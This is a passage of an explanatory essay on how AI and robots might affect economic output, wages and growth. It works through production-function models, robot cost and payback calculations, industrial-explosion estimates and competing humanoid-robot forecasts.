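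Gao and Huang (2026) took a more detailed approach, using language models to break 1,961 O*NET activities into 15,817 smaller actions and calibrating the results with 31 experts. On an automation index from 0 to 1, physical work with tools averaged 0.054, while planning and design averaged 0.499. These scores support the distinction between the engineer's work and the fitter's, but they don't measure how many hours people spend on each.

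### What happens when one input stays fixed?

A count of tasks can't determine how much output would rise. If AI made designs and plans almost free, firms might use far more of them to save physical work, or they might find that better plans were no use without more fitters. Economists represent these possibilities with a production function, a formula that gives output in terms of inputs. A common one is

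$$Y = \left[aI^{\rho} + (1-a)P^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

- $Y$ is output.
- $I$ is the amount of intelligence work, meaning work that needs no body.
- $P$ is the amount of physical work.
- $a$ is the weight on intelligence work. If $I$ and $P$ both start at 1, $a$ is also the share of income that intelligence work earns at the start.
- $\rho$ determines how easily one input can replace the other.

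The elasticity of substitution is $1/(1-\rho)$. It gives the percentage by which firms change the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. At an elasticity of zero, firms can use the inputs only in fixed proportions, like one driver per truck. With a higher elasticity, they can replace more physical work with thinking, for example by holding a video call instead of flying someone to a meeting.

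Take $a = 0.5$ and keep $P$ at 1 while $I$ grows. If the elasticity is 0.5, $\rho$ is −1 and the formula becomes

$$Y = \frac{1}{0.5/I + 0.5}$$

As $I$ grows, $0.5/I$ shrinks towards zero and $Y$ approaches 2. Even unlimited intelligence can only double output. If the elasticity is 0.8, $\rho$ is −0.25 and the ceiling is $0.5^{-4}$, or 16 times the starting output. At an elasticity of 1 or more there is no ceiling. (The formula doesn't work at exactly 1, where $\rho$ is zero, so economists use $Y = I^{a}P^{1-a}$.)

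| Increase in intelligence work | Output at elasticity 0.5 | At 0.6 | At 0.8 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 2.6 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 2.8 | 8.3 | 32 |
| Without limit | 2 | 2.8 | 16 | No ceiling |

The elasticity hardly matters at first. A tenfold rise in intelligence work roughly doubles or triples output in every column, so we might learn little from AI's early effects about where growth would stop. Getting close to a high limit can also take an enormous increase in intelligence work. At an elasticity of 0.8, a thousand times as much intelligence work produces only about half of the possible 16-fold increase in output.

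When the elasticity is below 1, physical work also takes a growing share of income as intelligence work expands. At 0.5, a tenfold rise in intelligence work increases the physical share from 50% to 91%. Some of that income would go to workers such as fitters, and some to the owners of equipment such as cranes. This would give firms a strong reason to find more workers or build robots that could do the same jobs, and doubling $P$ in this way would double the ceiling on output.

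### Intelligence saturation

Kording, a neuroscientist, and Marinescu, a labour economist, use a fuller version of this function to argue that physical work will limit what AI can do for the economy. They call this "intelligence saturation", meaning that added intelligence helps less and less when the physical means of using it stay the same. In *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*, they give the example of a baseball batter. A more intelligent batter might predict the ball's path better, but no batter could hit a ball that was out of reach.

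Kording and Marinescu's model has two sectors. The intelligence sector uses workers and AI, which can replace each other fairly easily. The physical sector uses workers and physical capital, such as tools and buildings, which can't easily replace each other. This sector includes some highly skilled in-person work, such as surgery and classroom teaching. Workers move freely between the sectors until both pay the same wage. A production function combines the two sectors' output, with a baseline elasticity of substitution of 0.6 and a weight of 0.20 on physical work. Kording and Marinescu set the amount of physical capital by assuming that 30% of workers start in physical jobs.

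As AI takes over more intelligence tasks, output rises and workers move into physical jobs. Plentiful intelligence raises wages by making each physical worker more productive, for instance because the fitter always arrives with the right gasket. But the extra workers have to share the same physical capital, which lowers wages because a second fitter adds less if there is still only one crane. In the baseline, the first effect is stronger at the beginning and the second at the end, so wages rise and then fall. Doubling the physical capital makes wages rise faster and peak higher.

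These wage results depend heavily on parameters that Kording and Marinescu say they don't know precisely. Nobody has measured how easily intelligence can replace physical work across the economy, so they borrowed the value of 0.6 from studies of how easily machines replace workers in American manufacturing. They chose the weight of 0.20 to illustrate a rise and fall in wages, so the fall is not an independent prediction. When they raise the weight to 0.35, wages rise throughout.

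The fall in wages also depends on holding the amount of AI fixed while it takes over more tasks, a strange assumption for a technology whose price, by their account, halves about every six months. When they let the stock of AI double every six months, wages rise throughout automation and eventually level off. If it doubles every two years, wages rise more slowly but don't fall. In a version where the elasticity is 1.33, firms can replace physical work with intelligence more easily, so wages do fall, but they later recover and can grow without limit.

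Output could grow many times over before it saturates, even with Kording and Marinescu's cautious elasticity of 0.6. In the simple function above, reducing the weight on physical work from 0.5 to their 0.20 raises the ceiling from 2.8 to 11 times the starting output. Across the weights they test, the ceiling falls from about 32 times the starting output at 0.10 to about 5 times at 0.35.

As evidence for saturation, Kording and Marinescu point out that computers and communications technology added at most one percentage point a year to economic growth in the 1990s and 2000s, although the cost of computing halved about every two years. They also cite a Danish study in which workers who used AI chatbots saved about 3% of their time. Both findings fit their theory, but slow adoption could also explain them. The chatbots in the Danish study also couldn't do whole jobs, and workers may gain little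 from a weak assistant even if a strong one would transform their work.

A reader of their article objected that the model seems to leave out the possibility that AI could design robots and the factories to make them. Kording and Marinescu consider robots but expect slow progress. They put the average price of an industrial robot at more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, a halving roughly every 13 years. Large manufacturing construction projects take an average of 25.6 months to finish. But people designed those robots and ran those projects, so the figures are weak evidence about what AI could do. The model is most useful for the first few years, when the stock of machines and buildings can't change much.

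### How much would remote work add by itself?

In Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, Matthew Barnett estimates that automating remote work alone would double the size of the economy in his most conservative scenario. He thinks a more optimistic scenario, in which the economy grows more than tenfold, is more likely.

*Comment on Barnett (2025)* explains that Barnett had the language model GPT-4o decide which tasks people could do remotely. GPT-4o chose about 34% of them, and Barnett assumed these were largely the tasks AI would automate. He inferred the elasticity from the shift to remote work during the pandemic.

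Whether output could double or rise tenfold depends mostly on the elasticity. If intelligence work has a weight of 34% in the simple function, even unlimited intelligence can't double output unless the elasticity is at least 0.63. A tenfold rise requires an elasticity of about 0.85. Kording and Marinescu's value of 0.6 would limit output to 1.9 times its current level, close to Barnett's conservative scenario.

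The pandemic is a poor guide to how easily desk work can substitute for physical work. Many office workers could do their jobs from home, but they still depended on others to grow their food, deliver it and keep the electricity on. Their move home didn't show that a country could make up for fewer farmers or lorry drivers with more office workers. A better experiment would measure how physical output changes when firms get much cheaper design, planning and supervision. Jones and Tonetti calibrated a model of automation on 70 years of American history, but they chose the elasticity of substitution between tasks themselves.

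Barnett's conservative result is easier to accept. With most of the elasticities in this dispute, automating remote work could raise output by at least 50%, if enough AI were available. That would be an extraordinary change even if growth later stopped.

### Will AI eventually do the physical work?

Kording and Marinescu assume that people keep doing physical work. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that computers will be able to do it. His model begins with AGI that can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power. For physical tasks, he supposes that computers can control the necessary machines, and he sometimes treats energy and computing power as a single input. The quantity of any kind of work $\omega$ is

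$$X(\omega) = L(\omega) + \frac{Q(\omega)}{\alpha(\omega)}$$

Here $L$ is the work people do, $Q$ is the computing power used, and $\alpha$ is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human work. If $\alpha$ is 1,000 for fitting pumps, it takes 1,000 units of computing power to replace an hour of a fitter's work.

Restrepo calls a kind of work a "bottleneck" if output can keep growing without limit only when either the amount of that work or the value of an extra unit of it also grows without limit. He suggests that producing energy and maintaining infrastructure are examples. Other work is "supplementary", meaning the economy can keep growing without more of it. Hospitality and the arts may belong in this group.

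He proves that AI eventually takes over some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose only people repaired pumps and computers did everything else. As computing power grew, the economy would have more and more of everything except repaired pumps, so it would become worthwhile to use some of that power for repairs. People could keep working alongside the machines, but they would earn no more than the cost of the computing power they saved. As computing power grew without limit, labour's share of income would fall towards zero.

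A shrinking share of income for workers doesn't have to mean low wages. Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because people could keep producing things the old way. This argument fails if the old way requires something scarce that the AI economy also uses, such as land, though he expects AI to expand the supply of such things. Some workers might still earn unusually high wages for a while because computers couldn't yet replace their skill, then see those wages drop suddenly when AI learned the last task that needed it.

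These results describe what happens after unlimited growth in computing power, and they give no date. They also assume that machines can do all physical work at some finite cost. If robots can't learn some of that work, such as working behind a flange, Restrepo's conclusion doesn't follow, even if his mathematics is correct.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) divides work into cognitive and physical tasks and assumes that replacing a person takes far more computing power for physical ones. If some essential physical task cannot be automated, labour keeps a share of income forever. The paper uses a production function with an elasticity of substitution of 1 between cognitive and physical work, so that share equals the function's weight on physical work.

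In his numerical example, cognitive and physical work have equal weights. Replacing an hour of human work takes $10^{14}$ operations if the work is cognitive and $10^{21}$ if it is physical. Computers can perform $10^{22}$ operations a year at first, and this capacity grows by about 22% a year. AI can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after about 92. Between those two points, labour receives about half of all income.

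The 80-year gap follows directly from these assumptions. The time until AI can do all the work of one kind is

$$t = \frac{1}{g}\ln\frac{\alpha L}{Q_0}$$

where $g$ is the growth rate of computing power, $L$ is the number of hours people work in a year and $Q_0$ is the starting amount of computing power. With $g$ at 0.2, making physical work ten times cheaper to automate would bring the date forward by 11.5 years.

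Bara's example also has a small workforce. It works a billion hours a year, which he equates to about 500,000 full-time workers, compared with some 160 million people employed in the United States. The starting amount of computing power appears to have a more serious problem with units. Bara cites an estimate that the world's AI computers could perform about $10^{22}$ operations a second in 2025, but his example starts with $10^{22}$ operations a year, which is about 32 million times less. He is right that his choice of units doesn't change the direction of his results, but it does change the dates.

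| Assumptions | Years until AI can do all the physical work |
|---|---|
| Bara's original values | 92 |
| Computing power doubles every year | 27 |
| 160 million workers | 121 |
| $10^{22}$ operations a second | 6 |
| 160 million workers and $10^{22}$ operations a second | 35 |

These dates aren't forecasts, partly because the model treats a lack of robots, sensors and training data as a lack of computing power. Bara's useful result is the general one that a large enough difference in cost between cognitive and physical automation could preserve labour's share for a long time, though his numbers don't show whether that would be years or decades.

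### If people have to do one task in 20

Binder thinks a few tasks that machines can't do would limit output less than these models suggest, because the people who used to do everything else could move to those tasks. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. Similarly, if each building took a tenth of the labour it does now, today's construction workers could put up ten times as many.

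If each unit of output still needs a share $s$ of the labour it needs today, and everyone moves into the remaining work, output can rise by a factor of $1/s$, or 20 if $s$ is 5%.

The argument therefore assumes that machines already do most physical work. If AI took over only the 34% of tasks that GPT-4o classed as remote, people would still have to do the other 66%, and moving everyone into those tasks would raise output by about half. In Binder's industrial economy, where manual work is 33% of the labour, output could triple if people did all the manual tasks and machines did everything else. For output to grow 20-fold, robots would have to take over most of the manual work as well. Binder expects them to, and he guesses that today's technology would fail at a few percent of tasks, which is close to one in 20. But reallocating workers doesn't make robots more likely to be able to do that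 work.

Even if the 5% is right, the freed workers may lack the necessary skills. An accountant can't repair pumps in a chemical plant without training, and some people could never do it safely. If only one worker in five could learn the remaining tasks, output could grow fourfold before labour ran short. Instructions from an AI might speed up the training, but most novices who had them in the virology trial still didn't finish the job. In Restrepo's model, skills can be useful for all kinds of work or for only one. Kording and Marinescu assume that people change sectors at no cost, though they acknowledge that the real costs are usually substantial.

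*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes the delay in a model of the years to 2030. In the model, workers who lose their jobs to AI have to search for new ones in other occupations, and some are unemployed while they look. In the mildest of three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030, and unemployment rises by a tenth of a percentage point. Far more people would have to retrain if AI took over all remote work. They would have years to do so if that happened gradually, but if it happened suddenly, the shortage of fitters would be worst in the first years afterward.

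The 20 plants that each need a fitter for an hour may also be far apart. If he travels for an hour in each direction, each repair takes three hours of his time, and the 20-fold increase shrinks to less than sevenfold. Lee's example of the mine in Chile raises the same problem. Owners could reduce travel by building new plants close together and saving up small repairs for a single visit. But unexpected failures can't always wait, so they may have to pay some fitters to stand by, which would use up some of the freed hours.

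The figure of one task in 20 is also an average. Some industries would need much more human help than others, and a growing industrial economy would need more construction, installation and repair, where the awkward manual jobs are concentrated. If the industries that had to grow fastest still needed people for one task in ten, output could rise tenfold instead of 20-fold. Other employers would also compete for these workers. Binder accepts that customers may still want people to look after children or sing, and that these services would become expensive relative to manufactured goods. If half the workforce stayed in jobs like these, the possible increase would halve again, to fivefold.

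These objections reduce the 20-fold figure a great deal, but they don't restore the low ceilings of the simplest production function, which held physical work fixed when people could in fact move into it. Even a three- or four-fold rise in output would be far outside anything rich countries have experienced in a few years. Binder also thinks that by the time production had grown 20-fold, someone would probably have worked out how to automate the last tasks. Firms would certainly want to, because the few people who could do those tasks would be very expensive. But high wages for fitters won't by themselves produce a robot fingertip that can feel a screw thread catch, and the remaining tasks would be the ones on which earlier robots had failed.

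## Once AI can control robots, how fast could they take over physical work?

Even if AI could control a robot as well as people control their own bodies, the chemical plant and every other employer would still have to buy robots, install them and keep them running. The speed of the change would depend on how many robots manufacturers could build, how soon each one earned back its cost, and how much robots could help make more robots.

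### How many robots are there, and what do they cost?

Factories had about 5 million industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026). They installed more than 600,000 that year, and the total rose by 9%. At that rate, it would double in about eight years. Most of these robots are fixed arms, so better control would make many of them more useful but wouldn't enable them to do a fitter's job.

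Humanoids are much rarer, but their numbers are growing faster. Companies shipped just over 13,000 in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia (Fortune, 2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives a somewhat higher figure. Companies shipped more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to Counterpoint's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). The total for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026).

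Only 13% of the humanoids in Counterpoint's half-year count went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics, together about 4,000 robots. A rival firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted 19,100 shipments in the same period and said that over 70% were for industrial and commercial use, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). The two firms may define their categories differently, since a robot that greets visitors at a theme park is arguably commercial.

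Humanoid robot prices have fallen quickly. Hindustan Times reports that the average price of Unitree's humanoids fell 72%, from 593,400 yuan (about $82,600) in 2023 to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000) in 2025. Some of the drop probably comes from selling smaller robots, because the company's main model, the G1, is the size of a child and costs around $13,500. But similar machines have become cheaper too. One of the first humanoids in Ludovic Righetti's laboratory cost about $1 million in the mid-2000s, and an equivalent now costs around $50,000.

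Announced production targets are a poor guide to how many robots will be built. In January 2025 Elon Musk said Tesla would build 10,000 Optimus robots that year, but a year later he spoke of several hundred, according to IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027* (2026). Two people in the supply chain put the figure close to 1,000, according to Fast Company's *Elon Musk fails to deliver on his Cybercab and Optimus promises* (2026). Later supply-chain reports said Tesla would be making 1,000 a week by the end of September 2026. Tesla announced its first production-quality robots only in late October, so it almost certainly missed that date. Musk now wants 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026).

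Tesla's experience also shows that re-equipping a car factory can be quicker than getting the robot's design and production right. According to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026), the company cleared out the lines for two of its car models in 46 days and has already installed most of the equipment for making up to a million robots a year. It still has to work out about 10,000 components and production details. The robot's hands are among the unsolved problems, and Musk doesn't expect to fix the remaining faults in design, reliability and lifespan until the end of 2027.

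Chinese companies have sometimes beaten forecasts. In June 2026, Fortune reported that Morgan Stanley expected China to sell about 28,000 humanoids that year. Worldwide shipments passed that number well before the end of September, and nearly all of them were Chinese. UBTECH, which sells mainly to car and electronics factories, raised its 2026 target for its industrial model from 2,000–3,000 robots to 5,000.

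A shortage of parts could slow all robot makers. Alden explains in *The robot boom has a magnet problem* that the motors in a robot's joints must be strong for their size and currently need magnets made with rare-earth elements. China restricted exports of these magnets in 2025, and Musk complained that this had affected Tesla's Optimus robot, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla's robotics ambitions rest on the knife edge of US-China trade relations*. McKinsey warns in *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* that the suppliers of many of the most critical and expensive parts are still early in preparing for large-scale production.

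### When does a robot pay for itself?

Employers will buy robots in large numbers if the robots soon earn back what they cost. If a robot costs $C$ to put to work, replaces labour that costs $w$ an hour, works $h$ hours a day and is $s$ times as fast as a person, the number of days this takes is

$$T = \frac{C}{w\,h\,s}$$

In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot replaces a $30-an-hour worker and works around the clock at human speed. It does $720 worth of work a day and pays for itself in six weeks.

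Today's robots are much slower than that. A robot that works 12 hours a day at a quarter of human speed does only three hours of human work, worth $90 a day, and takes about 11 months to pay for itself. The purchase price may also be a small part of the total cost. McKinsey partner Ani Kelkar says in Jacobs, *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead*, that only around $20 of every $100 spent on deploying robots today goes on the machine. If that held for the $30,000 robot, deploying it would cost $150,000 in total.

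A person may also have to stand by to help. If one worker paid $30 an hour looks after twelve robots, that adds $2.50 an hour to the cost of running each robot.

| Conditions | Net value of a day's work | Cost to put to work | Time to pay for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed, 24 hours a day | $720 | $30,000 | 6 weeks |
| Quarter speed, 12 hours a day | $90 | $30,000 | 11 months |
| The same, with one helper for twelve robots | $60 | $30,000 | 16 months |
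| Quarter speed, 12 hours a day, full deployment cost | $90 | $150,000 | 4½ years |
| The same, with one helper for twelve robots | $60 | $150,000 | Nearly 7 years |

These figures leave out electricity, computing, repairs, interest, and damage from the robot's mistakes. They also assume that the robot lasts long enough to pay for itself. One that wore out after three years would never earn back $150,000 at $90 a day. If workers cost $5 an hour instead of $30, every payback time without a helper would be six times as long. On the other hand, employing someone means paying for benefits, breaks and management as well as their wage.

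Kelkar's ratio may not last either. Most of the extra $80 pays for systems that protect people from heavy, fast machines. A light humanoid might need fewer of these systems, and a factory without people would need hardly any. The existing chemical plant would save the least, because fitters and robots would share the space between the pipes.

Robots should also get cheaper as companies make more of them. *How quickly could robots scale up?* (Todd, 2025) starts from a humanoid that costs $100,000 and assumes the cost falls by 20% each time production doubles, as it did for solar energy. A thousandfold increase in production is about ten doublings, which would cut the cost to $100,000 × 0.8¹⁰, or about $10,700. The result depends heavily on this 20% rate. Todd notes that estimates for other industries range from 5% to 40%, which would put the cost after ten doublings at about $60,000 and $600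 respectively.

### Robots that build robots

Cheap robots could help make more robots, a process Davidson and Hadshar call an industrial explosion. In their account, AI-directed human labour eventually reaches the limits of what people's bodies can do. Demand for more physical work then drives companies to automate, at first partly with humanoids, because most equipment suits people, and later with machines of more efficient shapes. The self-copying would happen across a large set of factories rather than within a single robot, with some factories making motors, others making the machine tools for the motor factories, and so on.

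Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how quickly such a system could double. One compares what factories produce with what they are worth. American manufacturing adds value each year equal to about half the value of its buildings and machines, so putting all of that into new buildings and machines would double the stock in about two years. Paying for labour would slow this down. But factories without people could run day and night, and Davidson and Hadshar guess that good AI management would make the process two to four times faster. They estimate a doubling time of about a year or less.

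Their other method is a payback calculation like Binder's. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would pay for a $100,000 robot in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years because the robots would need new factories, and building a factory in weeks would be very expensive, if possible at all. They then lower the estimate to about a year to account for cheap AI engineering, though they trust this method less than the first.

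Neither estimate is precise, and the note puts the first doublings at around a year in its main text but at "a few years" at the end of its appendix. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years, by the note's count. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years at times of high demand, but people were designing and building those.

They also expect each doubling to take less time than the last, because companies learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. If robots become half as expensive to make, the same factories can produce twice as many. Across the whole economy, costs have halved after about three doublings of production, a fall of about 20% per doubling, which matches Todd's figure. Suppose the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, the next three take three months each, and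 so on. The total would never exceed six years, however many doublings there were.

That can't literally happen, so some physical limit would have to stop it. Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the shortest time in which complex machines could double, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. They acknowledge that a single kind of equipment that didn't get cheaper could limit the growth of everything else. The calculation goes far beyond anything robot makers have done, and its projections for the early years are much more credible than those for later ones.

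### How fast could a fully automated economy grow?

Binder's estimate uses far more data. It starts from the same input-output tables as his count of manual tasks. These tables cover 402 industries and record, for example, how much electricity and ore go into aluminium. Companion tables record the buildings and machines each industry owns. Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to predict, to within a couple of percentage points, how much steel the United States would need in 1950.

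With robots and chips in place of workers, Binder asks how fast the economy could grow if it used everything it made to make more. In simplified form, the equation is

$$x = Ax + Dx + gKx$$

- $x$ is a list of how much each industry produces in a year.
- $A$ gives the materials and services each industry uses up for each unit it produces.
- $D$ gives the buildings and machines it has to replace because they wear out.
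- $K$ gives the buildings and machines it needs in order to operate.
- $g$ is the growth rate.

So everything the economy produces goes into current production, replacements or expansion, and nothing goes to consumers. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest $g$ at which this is possible, along with the mix of industries that achieves it. The mix matters because a country that makes a lot of clothes and few machine tools can't expand its factories quickly.

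With only one industry, the calculation is simple. Suppose every dollar of capital yields 70 cents a year after paying for materials and wear, and the owners turn all of it into new capital. After $t$ years, each dollar has become

$$e^{0.7t}$$

dollars, which is 2.01 after one year. The growth is more than 70% because machines built in January are already helping to build others in February. If the owners reinvested only half of the yield, doubling would take two years.

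Binder finds that a fully automated economy using 2017 American production methods could double about once a year. Growth today is much slower, mainly because there would be nobody to staff extra factories if we built them. People consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. Robots would remove the shortage of workers, so it would make sense to reinvest much more.

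Robots are a small part of this economy's costs. Binder says that growth wouldn't change significantly even if robots and chips cost ten times as much. That seems too strong, since in the detailed version of his calculation, the higher costs lengthen the doubling time from about 15 months to just over two years at current operating hours. An economy that doubled every two years would still be unlike any in history.

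In the payback example, Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot works at human speed day and night. A robot that does three hours' worth of work a day instead of 24 is equivalent to one that costs eight times as much, which is within the range he tested. If deployment also cost five times the price of the machine, the robot would in effect cost 40 times as much, which is far outside that range. His result can therefore hold even if robots are slow, but only in workplaces where they are cheap to install.

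### Starting from today's economy

The yearly doubling applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has many shops, offices and houses but few machine-tool factories and almost no autonomous robots. Binder therefore built a second model, with 71 groups of industries, to calculate the fastest way to move the actual American economy to the new mix without reducing what people consume.

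In this model, total production takes several years to double. Industries that make machinery and metals double within months, because they are small compared with what rapid growth would require. Electricity production takes longer, about four years to double and another two to double again, because the power industry is already large and needs a lot of expensive equipment. The number of robots rises from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. If people saved only 30% of output and new buildings and machines took a year to come into use, energy production would still double within seven years.

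The delay also depends little on how much investors put in at the start. In a simpler version of the model, investing 13% of the country's output in automated factories doubles total output in about five years, while investing 0.1% doubles it in about twelve. The gap is only about seven years because the factories' reinvestment soon outgrows the outside investment.

Robot makers might be able to build enough robots. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) imagine that robots suddenly become able to do most manual tasks. They examine how quickly production of similar products has grown, how long factories take to build, and which parts could run short. According to Binder, Epoch AI's analysis found that companies could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged. That is 100 to 300 times the roughly 50,000 that Counterpoint expects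 for 2026.

Binder expects the surge to make investors bid against each other for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would become more expensive at first and factories might hire more people. Robots would probably cost more than $30,000 in those years, so they would take longer to pay for themselves just when employers most wanted them. The plant might also have to compete with robot factories for its fitter.

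### What could slow the growth?

Factories take time to build, and money tied up in an unfinished factory produces nothing. In the one-industry version, suppose that capital starts working $L$ years after someone pays for it. The output that paid for today's new machines then came from a smaller economy, and the growth rate has to satisfy

$$g = 0.7\,e^{-gL}$$

A delay of six months lengthens the economy's doubling time from 12 months to about 16, and a delay of two years lengthens it to about 24. Kording and Marinescu put the time to complete large American manufacturing projects at 25.6 months. Builders spend the money gradually, so the average delay per dollar is about half that, and the economy would double in about 19 months. Binder also finds that the doubling time stays well under two years with realistic delays.

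A shortage of one specialized input could be a bigger obstacle than slow construction, because broad industry tables can hide it. The most advanced chips, for example, depend on a few extremely complex factories. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* argues that AI doing all digital office work at ten times human speed would probably not greatly increase these factories' output over the next decade. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could build many more chip factories than usual to make up for the delay. But he has also said he hasn't examined chips in detail and might have missed a problem hidden within a larger industry. Broad tables could also hide shortages of magnets or of durable robot fingers, which no industry yet makes in bulk.

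Energy and minerals are a more gradual limit. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so Binder argues that even large increases in its costs would have little effect overall. Copper is one of the harder cases, because the average ore has gone from about 2% copper in 1900 to about 0.5% now, and miners have to process twice as much rock each time that share halves. Manufacturers can replace much of the copper with aluminium, which is abundant but makes motors somewhat larger. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. At today's costs, an economy that switched to solar power, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one year to double in size.

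Those arguments concern supply over decades, but robot companies also need magnets in the short term. In S&P Global, the market researcher Ryan Castilloux says that making ten billion robots by 2040 would require several times today's production of copper, lithium and rare-earth magnets for the robots alone. The minerals exist, but supplying them at that scale requires new mines and refineries, so shortages are more likely to slow the early years of production than to limit how many robots can eventually be built.

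Critics could also object that companies would soon abandon the production methods of 2017. Binder agrees, but thinks better methods would make growth faster. Factories without people don't need offices, canteens or driver's cabs. Some older methods might also become attractive again if labour cost almost nothing. A steel mill in 1947 employed far more people per ton of steel than a modern one, but needed less machinery. With changes like these, he estimates that the economy could double every four to eight months. This range is less reliable than the yearly figure because it depends on guesses about how far companies could change each process. Assuming fixed methods could also overstate growth, because it means assuming that robots can already perform every step of the old processes.

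Governments could forbid or restrict the robots. Binder accepts that regulation would slow their spread but doubts it could stop them everywhere, since any country that allowed them would become much richer and more powerful within a few years. He says such an economy could be built almost anywhere. That may be true eventually, but in the early years only a few countries make the advanced chips and the magnets, and China's export restrictions in 2025 showed that one government can delay a robot maker on another continent. Local workplace safety rules could also keep robots out of existing plants for a long time, even where new automated factories were legal.

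It isn't obvious who would buy all this output. Binder replies that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical production, even before counting new products. But people whose jobs had disappeared might not have the money to buy it, and tenfold growth is only a little over three doublings. Further growth would depend on governments and companies continuing to invest to stay ahead of their rivals, which Binder expects them to do. He calculates that if the economy reinvested only half of what it made, both the economy and the supply of consumer goods would double every 20 months.

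The last objection comes from the person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, on a discussion forum. They commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. The objection is right about his growth rate, which is a maximum for an economy that has chosen to grow and in which machines do all the work. Binder's case that an explosion is likely rests on separate arguments about competition and profit. These arguments make it plausible that somebody would try to start one, but he has no data on them comparable to the input-output tables. His calculation is more useful against economists who think rapid growth would be impossible even with full automation, because they would have to explain which input runs out.

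### Why do the forecasts differ so much?

Forecasts of robot numbers range even more widely than estimates of growth. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts that companies will ship over 510,000 humanoids a year by 2030. Gizmochina's *Chinese robot company AGIBOT took 39% of the global humanoid market* (2026) reports Omdia's forecast of nearly 2.6 million a year by 2035. Alden contrasts Goldman Sachs's pessimistic case with a prediction by Musk that, converted to robots per year, is more than a thousand times higher.

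| Forecast | Who made it | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| A robot that can assemble others like itself in under two years | Alex Gajewski, in Hindustan Times | Now |
| 510,000 humanoids a year by 2030 | IDC | Now |
| 700,000 humanoids a year by 2035 | Goldman Sachs's pessimistic case, in Alden | Now |
| 2.6 million humanoids a year by 2035 | Omdia, in Gizmochina | Now |
| 10 billion humanoids by 2040 | Elon Musk, in Alden | Now |
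| "Many years", perhaps decades, to overcome the obstacles to general physical work | Understanding AI | Now |
| Tens of millions of robots within a few years | Binder | When AI can do human cognitive work |
| A billion robots a year within five years | Todd | When robots can do human physical jobs |

Some of these people disagree less than they appear to, because they count from different starting points. Binder says nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. If it arrived in 2045 and robots spread within five years, he and Understanding AI could both be right. But Gajewski's forecast conflicts with Understanding AI's, since both start from today's robots.

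Even so, Gajewski may be predicting something fairly modest. A robot could assemble others like itself in one laboratory, using motors, chips and hands that people and other machines made elsewhere. Davidson and Hadshar's explosion requires machines to make all of those parts too, as well as the machines that make them, which needs most of heavy industry.

The forecasters also differ on whether robots will learn physical work in general or one task at a time. Understanding AI points out that companies have already used conventional machines to automate most of the single tasks that justify great effort. If each new task needs its own expensive training, most of the remaining jobs won't be worth automating, and robot makers will find few buyers for millions of robots. Todd and Binder assume this problem will have been solved. A billion robots a year would make sense only if employers could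 use almost any robot for almost any job.

The other large difference is how long production can keep doubling. Even IDC's ordinary market forecast implies that humanoid production will grow by nearly 95% a year until 2030. If production started at 50,000 in 2026 and doubled every year until 2040, companies would have made about 1.6 billion humanoids by then. Reaching Musk's 10 billion would require production to multiply by about 2.3 every year for fourteen years. Goldman Sachs's pessimistic case requires growth of only about 34% a year.

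Steady doubling would also make the quality of the robots less important than it seems. Suppose a billion people each do 2,000 hours of physical work a year. About 230 million robots working nonstop at human speed could replace them, and with yearly doubling from 50,000, companies would reach that total in 2038. If each robot did only three hours' worth of work a day, it would take about 1.8 billion of them, but companies would reach that total in 2041, three years later. (Both dates ignore robots that wear out.) The estimate doesn't apply to work that robots can't do at any speed. It also assumes that customers would keep buying twice as many slow robots every year, but if each robot did only $90 worth of work a day, many customers would wait for a better one.
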